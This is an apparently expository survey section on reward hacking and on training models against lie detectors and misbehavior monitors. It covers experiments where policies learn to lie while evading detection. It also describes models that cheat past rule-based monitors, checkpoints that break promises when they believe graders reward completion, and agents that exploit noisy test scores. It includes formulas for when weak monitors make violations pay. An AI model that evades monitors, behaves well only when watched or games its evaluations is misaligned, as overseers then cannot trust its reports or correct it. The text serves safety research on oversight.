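A short run can also end before anything goes wrong. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit flaws in the reward. The onset can vary between runs with the same settings, because the outputs that the policy happens to sample early on affect what it learns next. The paper therefore treats the onset as a probability distribution. If one run of 100 steps shows no reward hacking, a second still might, and neither result is much evidence about behavior at step 500.

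### Changes that break a forecast

A forecast made with one optimizer is least reliable for another that uses the proxy's scores differently. The clearest example is moving from best-of-n to PPO, but settings within reinforcement learning also matter. *SimHack* finds that the onset of hacking is sensitive to several parts of the training recipe, which includes the learning rate, the number of outputs per prompt and the order of the prompts. A forecast can be adjusted for some changes. When Wang and colleagues switched to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, they could still predict how formatting and length would respond once they made the same adjustment to the forecast.

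Changing the starting model can change the size of the effect and the ranking of proxies. For their best-of-16 tests, Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that even a good reward model could improve little on a random pick, and results on the different tests no longer agreed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that how process reward models, which score each step of a solution, compare with one another depends on the model that writes the solutions. A developer who upgrades that model should therefore repeat the test, even if the proxy hasn't changed.

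The choice of test prompts matters more when forecasting the result of PPO than of best-of-n. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for several categories of prompt. For mathematics, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimized policy's answers was 0.61 with best-of-n but only 0.15 with PPO. They suggest this is because PPO trains on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category affects its behavior in others. They also reworded some of the test prompts without changing their meaning. This hardly affected the best-of-n forecast, but the PPO forecast got worse as they reworded more prompts.

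The curve's general shape may be more robust than the ranking of proxies. Gao and colleagues saw curves that looked similar when they repeated their experiments on a model that answers questions by browsing the web.

Greater capability is the hardest change to test for in advance. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may break down, perhaps abruptly, once a policy can manipulate the proxy. A test on a weaker model wouldn't reveal this, because the weaker model can't carry out the manipulation. All the training experiments in this section used policies with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models are likely to have. Forecasting results for those models from cheap tests therefore means extrapolating to greater capability as well as to more optimization pressure.

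## The test applied to lie detectors and misbehavior monitors

If a developer trains a model using a lie detector and then detects fewer lies, the model may have become more honest, or the detector may be missing more of the model's lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both outcomes with the same dataset in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They could tell the two apart because they measured lying separately from detections.

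### Training with a lie detector

Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 conversations. In each one, the assistant's instructions contain several facts, and a user asks about one of them. In one example, the assistant works for an entertainment app whose internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. Of the two prepared answers, one admits the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as a lie only if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicts it, so the researchers knew which answer in each pair was the lie.

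The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers used 5 percent of the data, with its true labels, to train the lie detector. It was a probe that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were going to train. The true labels stood in for the work of careful, expensive reviewers.
2. The detector checked all the remaining answers. Each flagged answer went to a simulated careful reviewer, who recognized lies and disliked them. Each unflagged answer went to a simulated cheap labeler, who preferred lies to the truth.
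3. These verdicts became rewards of 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a flagged lie. If the rewards in a pair were R₁ for the truth and R₂ for the lie, the lie won the comparison with probability exp(R₂)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). An unflagged lie therefore won 73 percent of the time and a flagged one 12 percent. (The paper gives 5 percent for flagged lies, but its formula yields 12.)
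4. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimized the policy against it with GRPO. In separate runs, they trained the policy directly on the comparisons with DPO.

The detector's verdicts reached the policy only through the comparisons, so the policy was never optimized directly against the detector's score.

The trained policies wrote new answers that had no labels, so GPT-4o judged whether each one was a lie. It agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a policy that usually lies from one that rarely does, but if the measured lying rate is 8 percent, most of the apparent lies could be judging errors.

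### Honest and deceptive policies

The detector's *true positive rate* is the share of lies that it flags. A developer can raise this rate by lowering the score at which the detector flags an answer, but the detector then flags more truthful answers too. Catching over 99 percent of the lies in DolusChat meant flagging more than 10 percent of the truthful answers.

| Training method | True positive rate | KL penalty | Answers that were lies |
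|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Less than half the default | About 90% |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | Any strength tested | Under 10% |

With GRPO, policies shifted abruptly from honesty to lying as the detector's true positive rate fell. They were mostly honest when the rate was above 90 percent, but lied in over 85 percent of their answers when it was below roughly 70 percent. The original model lied in about 22 percent of its answers, more often than the mostly honest policies did.

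The runs with different KL penalties are the closest thing in the study to a pressure test, because the penalty changes the optimization pressure but not the proxy. Changing the true positive rate changes the proxy itself. At a true positive rate of about 70 percent, lying approached zero under a strong penalty and reached about 90 percent under a weak one. At a true positive rate of about 90 percent, the penalty made much less difference.

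At the threshold used in training, the detector missed nearly all the lies of the deceptive policies, so a policy that lied 93 percent of the time would have looked almost perfectly honest if judged by detections alone. The raw scores were more informative because many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, with more false alarms.

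DPO policies lied much less often than GRPO policies, and their lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO samples several new answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score best. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO policies mostly learned how often the labelers preferred lies overall. When the detector's true positive rate was 82 percent, the labelers preferred the lie in about 23 percent of pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15 percent of its answers.

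A weakness in the reward model may partly explain why some GRPO policies were honest. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the comparisons contain few undetected lies, so the reward model has little chance to learn that such lies are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave also tried training the reward model on the exact rewards instead of comparisons. This reward model was more accurate, which also made it better at learning the detector's mistakes, and the detector needed a true positive rate about 15 percentage points higher before the policy became honest.

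### When a violation pays

The rewards determine how often a detector must catch violations to make them unprofitable. Suppose complying with a rule pays c, an undetected violation pays u and a detected one costs f. If the detector catches a violation with probability p, violating pays more on average when

(1 − p)·u − p·f > c, which means p < (u − c)/(u + f).

For example, suppose the reward is 0.4 for complying, 1 for an undetected violation and −1 for a detected one. Violating then has a higher expected reward than complying whenever the chance of detection is below 30 percent. The expected reward for violating is 0.6 at a 20 percent chance of detection and zero at 50 percent.

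False alarms raise this threshold. If the detector also penalizes 10 percent of compliant answers, the average reward for complying falls to 0.26 and the threshold rises to 37 percent. With no false alarms, raising the penalty for a detected violation from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold to 20 percent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that light penalties, and penalties from a monitor that caught few cases, did not reduce cheating. It also warns against making the penalty so large that it dominates the reward, since the model could learn mainly to avoid detection.

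With the rewards of 1, 2 and −1 in the lie-detector study, lying should earn less than honesty on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But GRPO policies lied in most of their answers when the detector caught about two thirds of the lies in the dataset. The formula assumes that the detection rate stays the same during training, but the detector caught far fewer of the trained policies' lies. A developer who uses the formula with the true positive rate from a fixed test set will therefore get a threshold that is too lenient.

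An average detection rate can mislead even if the detector never gets worse. Suppose it catches 90 percent of violations in half of all situations and 10 percent in the other half. The average is 50 percent, above the 30 percent threshold. But a policy that complies in the first half and violates in the second earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for complying everywhere. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues more generally that because the training record includes only the violations that someone or something noticed, training doesn't favor a policy that complies everywhere over one that complies only where violations are likely to be noticed. Adding checks increases the number of situations in which violations are noticed but changes nothing in the others.

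This argument concerns what the reward favors, which may differ from what the policy learns. A policy might learn to comply in checked situations and carry that over to unchecked ones. It may also never discover the strategy that earns the most reward, as seems to have happened with DPO. The threshold helps rule out monitors that are obviously too weak, but a developer still has to measure how the trained policy behaves.

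Random spot checks avoid part of the problem because they catch every kind of lie at the same rate, which optimization can't lower. In Cundy and Gleave's main setting, with a true positive rate of 80 percent, the method needs careful labels for about 54,600 of 120,000 answers. The same number of random checks would catch about 46 percent of lies, still above the one-third threshold. But half of the answers in that dataset were lies. If only 5 percent were, the detector would flag about 5 percent of answers for review, and checking that many at random would catch only about 5 percent of lies.

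### Cheating that the monitor misses

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), from MATS, Stanford, FAR AI and Anthropic, tested a monitor designed to catch every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Countdown-Code arithmetic puzzles described earlier, which a model can pass by cheating.

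The gold measure was a separate test function that the model couldn't edit. An answer counted as legitimate only if it passed both this function and the test the model had returned. To measure honest ability, the researchers also gave the model a version of the puzzles in which cheating was impossible.

Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7 percent of attempts. After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the monitor detected no cheating, but the gold measure showed cheating in about 26 percent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the threshold formula would predict. If the detection probability is zero, a violation that brings more reward than compliance will still do so however large the penalty is.

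The researchers then asked which model a developer would have chosen without the gold measure. They took the models trained with standard methods and ranked them by proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating. The top-ranked model had been trained with the penalty and cheated on 28 percent of attempts.

Their alternative, GRAFT, keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. It adds two small sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the set to be discarded. The model can still learn to cheat during training, but much of what it learns about cheating ends up in the parameters that the developer deletes afterward. Because the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the model gets no extra reward for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

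Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterward, it cheated on 1.6 percent, less than before reinforcement learning, and its success on the puzzles where cheating was impossible had risen by at least 16 percentage points. When the researchers updated both sets of parameters on every answer, the model's success was about the same, but it still cheated on roughly 22 percent of attempts. Deleting parameters evidently isn't enough without using the monitor to decide which ones to update.

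GRAFT also reduced cheating more than penalties did in six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, but it often improved performance on the intended task less. GRAFT can fail if what the discarded parameters learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. When the researchers swapped which kinds of cheating the monitor could detect in one of these tasks, the GRAFT-trained model cheated about 60 percent of the time.

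Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, so the 26 percent figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Their monitors were simple rules, and a language model acting as a monitor might miss different kinds of cheating. The results are promising for a method that tolerates an imperfect monitor, but GRAFT needs the same kind of gold measure as a penalty does, because without one a developer can't tell whether the cheating that the monitor misses has also stopped.

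### Signals that held up during training

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the lie-detector experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave, who both took part, had worried that larger reward models would need fewer examples to learn which lies went undetected. At true positive rates of 80 percent or below, larger reward models did express the preference for undetected lies more accurately, as they had feared. But larger policies also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which more than offset this effect. With a true positive rate of 99 percent, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 percent for the largest.

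These results are encouraging, because one might expect many safety methods to get worse with scale. Still, 14 percent is a lot of undetected lies, and the figure leaves out lies that the detector flagged. The researchers kept the KL divergence close to 0.15 in every run to compare models fairly, so they tested only one level of pressure per model. They acknowledge that very aggressive training might go further.

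Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that penalizes every flagged answer without sending it to a reviewer. If the detector flags a share q of truthful answers, telling the truth earns an average reward of 1 − 2q, and lying earns more whenever the true positive rate is below (1 + 2q)/3. With q at 50 percent, that threshold is 67 percent instead of 33 percent. They used a detector with a false positive rate of up to about 50 percent and a true positive rate of 99 percent. The version without a reviewer did no worse than the original, which fits the calculation because 99 percent is above the threshold.

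The detector produced many false positives when its training data differed from the answers it had to judge. In one case, it was trained on other models' answers and then used to judge those of an 8-billion-parameter model. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A developer should therefore measure the detector's false positive rate again on the policy's own answers.

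A probe can also stay accurate when its outputs affect reinforcement learning more directly. *Drop the Act* (2026) used one to reduce performative reasoning, in which a model continues to reason after settling on an answer. The gold labels came from forcing the model to answer early. On coding problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performative reasoning declined during training, and the frozen probe separated it perfectly from genuine reasoning throughout, with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe flagged fewer responses at every length, so shorter responses didn't explain the decline.

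The AUROC alone wouldn't rule out a problem. If every score fell by the same amount, the ranking would stay perfect while fewer responses exceeded a fixed threshold. The decline in the gold measure makes the result convincing, although it comes from one model and one kind of task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite an experiment that put deception probes directly into the reward. The model learned to hide deception from the probes under some settings, but not when the KL penalty or the weight on the probe penalty was high enough.

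Probes can supply rewards as well as penalties. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses some probes to detect invented details and others to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. The grading probes are also proxies, so testing this system under optimization pressure would require an independent fact check of the corrected answers.

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehavior. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded without detection fell from 56 to 6 percent. Because this measure counts undetected harm, an agent couldn't improve its result merely by reporting less. The training generalized to 15 environments unlike those used in training, and from misbehavior the agents were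 told to commit to misbehavior they chose themselves. It is unclear whether agents would keep reporting themselves if later training rewarded them for completing tasks and reporting lowered their scores.

### Detector comparisons without optimization

Most evaluations of lie detectors still use a fixed set of models and answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detected instructed lies better in more capable models. But the researchers left optimization pressure on the detectors out of the study's scope, and they describe training models directly against detectors as an important next step. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise evaluated eight existing probes, including one trained on DolusChat, on a dataset of personas that assert falsehoods.

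The detectors were fragile even without optimization. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on truthful answers, where chance is 50 percent. The three detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning had medians of 81 to 85 percent on instructed lies, but 50 to 65 percent on these trained ones. A language model that read the reasoning reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

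That selection was hard to avoid because, to label an answer as a lie, researchers must establish that the model believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The gold labels therefore cover only lies that are detectable in at least one way. DolusChat avoids this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts the conversation, but this definition doesn't cover a model's lies about its own goals.

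Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the decision threshold for a well-known probe. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies with a false positive rate of 1 percent. After correction, it caught 73.2 percent. In the DolusChat experiments, a drop of this size would lower the detection rate from a level at which GRPO produced honest policies to one close to where it produced deceptive policies, though those results don't transfer exactly to another detector.

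### Whether less visible misbehavior is a gold result

If both the monitor and an independent test find less misbehavior after training, the policy might have become more honest, or it might behave honestly only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second disposition *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They point out that a reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Even a test that records behavior accurately can't distinguish the two models under those conditions.

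The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they stated the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later needed it to finish the task.

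| Checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would look fairly honest in a test it believed rewarded honesty, and very dishonest in one it believed rewarded completion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports a similar change on a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

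Training that penalizes visible misbehavior may not solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that it might change only what the model believes graders reward in particular settings and leave its underlying preferences unchanged. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't train the checkpoints against a monitor. But it does show that behavior on the same task can depend heavily on what a model believes about grading, which is a good reason not to treat a low rate of misbehavior in recognizable tests as a gold result.

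Real audits can miss serious problems too. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

A developer could strengthen the gold measure by adding the two-belief comparison at a few levels of optimization pressure, such as for the starting policy and after the strongest optimization the developer plans to use. Running it at every level would probably be impractical because each comparison requires fine-tuning two copies of the policy. If misbehavior falls under both beliefs, the improvement is less likely to depend on what the policy expects a grader to reward. If it falls only when the policy believes the grader rewards honesty, the average could improve while behavior in ungraded situations stays the same.

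## Deciding whether to train on the metric

After measuring the curves, a developer can train on the proxy, train on it up to a limit, or keep it for evaluation only. No published standard specifies which results justify which decision. Khalaf and colleagues advise against optimizing a proxy that conflicts with the gold measure at every level of pressure. The curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 can be used to set a limit. The other criteria in the table are inferences from the experiments described earlier.

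| Decision | Results that support it | Origin of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the proxy | The gold score still rises well beyond the planned pressure, no serious failure grows, and a short training run agrees with best-of-n | Inference |
| Train up to a limit | The gold score rises and then falls, and the developer can locate the peak well enough to stop before it | Gao and colleagues for the curve, inference for the safety margin |
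| Evaluate only | The gold score falls from the start | Khalaf and colleagues |
| Evaluate only | The gold score never moves, or a serious failure grows even at low pressure | Inference |

A rising gold score isn't enough to justify training without a limit. In the drawer experiments, the robot's success rate rose while it opened the wrong drawer more often. Some reward models that did well under best-of-n barely improved the policy under PPO. A gold score that never changes is a reason to keep the proxy out of training, because training would bring no benefit and could make the proxy less useful for evaluation.

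### A stopping rule

Training up to a limit requires a rule for when to stop. The rule below is also an inference from the earlier evidence, not a published procedure.

1. Estimate the gold peak from pilot training runs. Refit the curve to many random resamples of the prompts to see how much the estimate varies.
2. Set the limit at the lower end of that range.
3. Keep measuring the gold score during the full run, and stop early if it falls.
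4. Halt if any failure on a list drawn up beforehand becomes clearly more common.

The pilot runs should use the same training method as the full run, since best-of-n peaks at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning. Suppose the pilot runs give a gold curve of d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. This curve peaks at 7.4 nats. If the ratio α/β has a standard error of 0.15, its 95 percent interval runs from 1.71 to 2.29, and the peak could be between 4.1 and 13.3 nats. The developer would therefore stop near the low end, at about 4 nats, which still achieves 96 percent of the maximum gain according to the fitted curve.

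More generally, stopping at x times the distance to the peak gives x(1 − ln x) of the highest gain under the reinforcement learning formula and x(2 − x) under the best-of-n formula.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the gain, best-of-n | Share of the gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 94% | 97% |
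| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | Far below the starting score | Below the starting score |

Stopping somewhat early gives up little of the gain, while going far past the peak can erase all of it and leave the gold score lower than it was at the start. But the interval includes only sampling error, not the chance that the formula is wrong or that the full run behaves differently from the pilots, so the gold checks during training are essential.

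The fourth step needs a threshold because failure rates fluctuate by chance. Suppose a failure occurs in 2 percent of the starting policy's outputs, and the developer checks 500 outputs at each of ten points in training. If training halts whenever a check finds 20 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is about 3 percent. A single check will trigger a halt about 98 percent of the time if the failure rate triples, but only about half the time if it doubles. A lower threshold makes sense for a very serious failure, even though it causes more false alarms.

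Some evidence suggests that stopping training based on an independent signal works. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that halts training runs based on their scores in downstream evaluations. In simulations that mixed healthy and overoptimized runs, 98 percent of its detections were correct and its false positive rate was 1.5 percent. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false positives, and waiting for the training loss to level off detected half as many of the overoptimized runs. The system still needs to be tested on records of real training runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than a KL penalty.

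*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a more cautious rule. The developer specifies a set of reward functions that might be the true one, and stops before further optimization could lower any of them. If the true reward is in the set, this provably avoids overoptimization. But a developer who follows the rule will often give up some real improvement, because just past the stopping point only one function in the set would normally fall, while most of the others would keep rising.

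### The cost of each mistake

Let A be the harm from training on a metric that fails, B the benefit lost by not training on a metric that would have worked, and p the probability that the metric fails. Training is the better choice on average when

p·A < (1 − p)·B, which means p < B/(A + B).

In the lie-detector experiments, training with an accurate detector reduced lying from about 22 to 8 percent of answers, and training with a poor one raised it to 93 percent. Taking these results as a rough guide, training could lower the lying rate by 14 percentage points or raise it by 71. If only the lying rate matters, a developer should train only if the chance of failure is below about 16 percent.

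A pressure test can bring the chance of failure below that threshold. Suppose 30 percent of candidate metrics would fail in full training, and the test rejects 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the good ones. Of the metrics that pass, 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 percent, would still fail in full training. In this example, training on a metric is reasonable only after it passes the test. These error rates are invented, and the experiments so far are too small to estimate the real ones.

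The harm also depends on when someone notices the failure. If gold checks reveal it before release, the developer loses a training run. If nobody notices, users get a model that misbehaves in ways the metric can't detect. Rejecting a good metric is easier to undo, because the developer can test it again later, but a known problem may remain in the model in the meantime.

### Selecting with a detector

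A developer who uses a metric only for evaluation can still improve the final model by discarding candidates that fail it. Matt MacDermott argued in the LessWrong post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that this differs in kind from training on the metric. In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an *aligned* model, one with the aims the developer intended. A detector passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones.

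Suppose the developer trains 100 models using random ideas from the list. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. The developer can keep discarding failures and trying new ideas until a model passes, which takes between five and six runs on average.

The alternative is to change the training objective to penalize failing the detector. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails has weights very similar to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably make the small change needed to pass and leave the model's aims unchanged. In that case every model passes, but still only 10 percent are aligned. MacDermott concedes that this half of the argument is an intuition about how training behaves, while the 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions.

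In the post's analogy for this difference, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and they test people by asking them to translate a sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street until one can translate it, and that person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to read it can look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

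Selection helps little if the detector is weak and aligned models are rare. MacDermott calculates that if 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

A commenter on the post objected that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. Either alignment is fairly easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. In the extreme case, every idea works with 10 percent probability and none works with 90 percent probability. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But if the first two models fail and the third passes, the chance is only about 1 percent, because the failures are strong evidence that no idea works. A developer who retries until something passes, and ignores the number of failures, gets an aligned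 model only 10 percent of the time. Developers should therefore count the discarded runs as evidence about the one that passed.

### The debate over training against detectors

People who oppose training against misalignment detectors worry mainly that developers may lose a way to check the model and that the model may learn to hide its misbehavior. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, another LessWrong post, makes the second worry precise by dividing the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers (whose deception a monitor can detect), and strong schemers (whose deception it can't).

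Suppose these three kinds have probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 percent. If training removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, their share goes to the other two kinds in proportion. Aligned models rise to 75 percent, but strong schemers also rise, to 25 percent. To prevent that increase, training must multiply the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by at least

R = 1 + P(weak schemer)/P(aligned),

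which is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3 in this example. The ratio would then rise from 3:1 to 9:1, leaving strong schemers at 10 percent. The more often the monitor catches models scheming, the larger R has to be. That is counterintuitive, because more examples of bad behavior might seem to make training more effective.

Selection has the same problem. A commenter pointed out that restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming has the same effect as the perfect filter in the formula. In MacDermott's example, 9 of the 100 models are misaligned but able to pass, and they make up half of the models that survive selection. This is still better than releasing one of the 100 at random, but worse if the developer would otherwise have noticed the misalignment and released nothing.

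Nobody knows how to measure R reliably. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others whose errors are unrelated. One commenter doubted that enough monitors with unrelated errors exist, and added that companies have an incentive to declare success once the most obvious measurement looks clean. Another commenter defended training to remove frequent, low-harm misbehavior, such as a model deliberately underperforming, because repeatedly seeing the same failure teaches researchers little and a model without it is more useful for safety research.

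Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes a broader case for studying such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training optimizes a proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow optimizing behavior but forbid optimizing internal activations. Some goals may be easier to specify through activations, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching. Nanda also doubts that developers would lose much by training on a lie detector, because no existing one seems trustworthy enough to serve as a final test.

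How the developer uses the detector may matter a great deal. Nanda is more worried about training that regularly updates a probe than about training against a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably train a new probe that works, but repeated updates push the model to remove anything a probe could find. Nanda also thinks that using the probe's score only as a reward is less concerning than letting the training algorithm calculate exactly how each activation affects the score. One commenter thinks a reward is worse, because the model may learn to evade other probes as well.

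The main reply to Nanda is that a developer needs at least one detector that played no part in training, because the detector used in training can't distinguish real improvement from evasion. The critic who makes this reply also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that detectors don't all fail at once, so if training defeats one kind of probe, another kind may still work.

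Supporters of training also argue that behaving well may be easier for a model than fooling several strong and diverse detectors at once. Whether this is true depends on how independent the detectors' errors are. The table extends MacDermott's example with a second, equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first's. In the last row, training against one detector is assumed to make half of all models aligned.

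| Strategy | Passing models that are aligned | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train against one detector, with no real improvement | 10% | 1 |
| Select with one detector | 50% | 5.6 |
| Select with both detectors | 90% | 11 |
| Train against one, then select with the other | 90% | 2 |

Training against a detector is worthwhile only if it changes the model's aims enough to make up for the lost evidence. In this example, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10 to 50 percent to match selection with both detectors. It would then need far fewer runs, which matters a lot when each run is expensive. But if the held-out detector misses the same problems as the one used in training, the 90 percent figure is much too high. The critics seem right that at least one strong detector should stay out of training, but the evidence doesn't support banning all such training, especially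 for common failures that people can check by other means.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) provides some evidence for using diverse proxies. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. For each of ten problems, five agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. For every problem, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The agents chose methods by their scores and never trained on the benchmark questions, so the result doesn't show that it would be safe to include these benchmarks directly in a reward.

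### Choosing among many runs

A team that trains many variants and keeps the one with the best score is applying best-of-n to whole models instead of individual outputs. Choosing among 150 variants corresponds to 4.0 nats of pressure on the distribution of trained models, on top of any optimization within each run. Failed experiments count towards n even if the team never reports them.

If the team chooses a variant by its gold score, the gold measure becomes a target too. Suppose every variant gives acceptable answers half the time, and the team checks 500 answers from each. Each variant's measured rate then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, chance alone will make the best of 10 variants appear about 3.4 points better than average, the best of 150 about 5.9 points, and the best of 10,000 about 8.6 points.

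Automated researchers make a large n practical. Anthropic's summary of the study by Chen and colleagues, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution that the humans couldn't revise their ideas, and that the agents' result is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

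*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents exploiting this kind of noise. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Their score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

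The agents could submit predictions on the test questions as often as they liked and see the score each time. The labels were hidden, but the test set was no longer independent of the search. One of the agents' tricks was to try many random seeds and keep those that happened to score well. Limiting submissions stopped such behavior only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scores.

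Much of the improvement was probably real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another top method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't adapt it well enough, so this isn't clear evidence of overfitting. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), which describes agents that choose training data, also reports that repeatedly optimizing against the same feedback risks overfitting to it.

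### Keeping a gold set sealed

A sealed gold set is a group of gold checks that nobody uses to choose methods, settings or stopping points. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents optimized for one group of benchmarks. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, so that benchmark served as a validation set. The final test was Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and nobody used its results for selection. The chosen methods reduced misbehavior in almost all of the Petri comparisons.

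The stopping rule above also uses up gold checks. If a developer measures ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the best gold score, that score is probably too high because it was selected for being the best. Gold checks that weren't used to choose the checkpoint would give an unbiased estimate.

Each answer from a gold set reveals something about it, so a developer can also limit what the answers contain. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a system called REUSE for a search that tests every new candidate on the same set. The search learns only which candidate, if any, replaces the current version. The standard of evidence rises over time, because later candidates may depend on earlier decisions. For a 5 percent chance of any false improvement in the whole search, each comparison gets an error budget of

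δ = 0.05 / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹],

where t is the current round, p is the number of replacements so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. The factor C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ counts the possible histories of earlier decisions. The smallest improvement that the system can reliably detect with n gold checks is about √(2q · ln(2/δ)/n), where q is the share of checks on which the old and new versions get different results.

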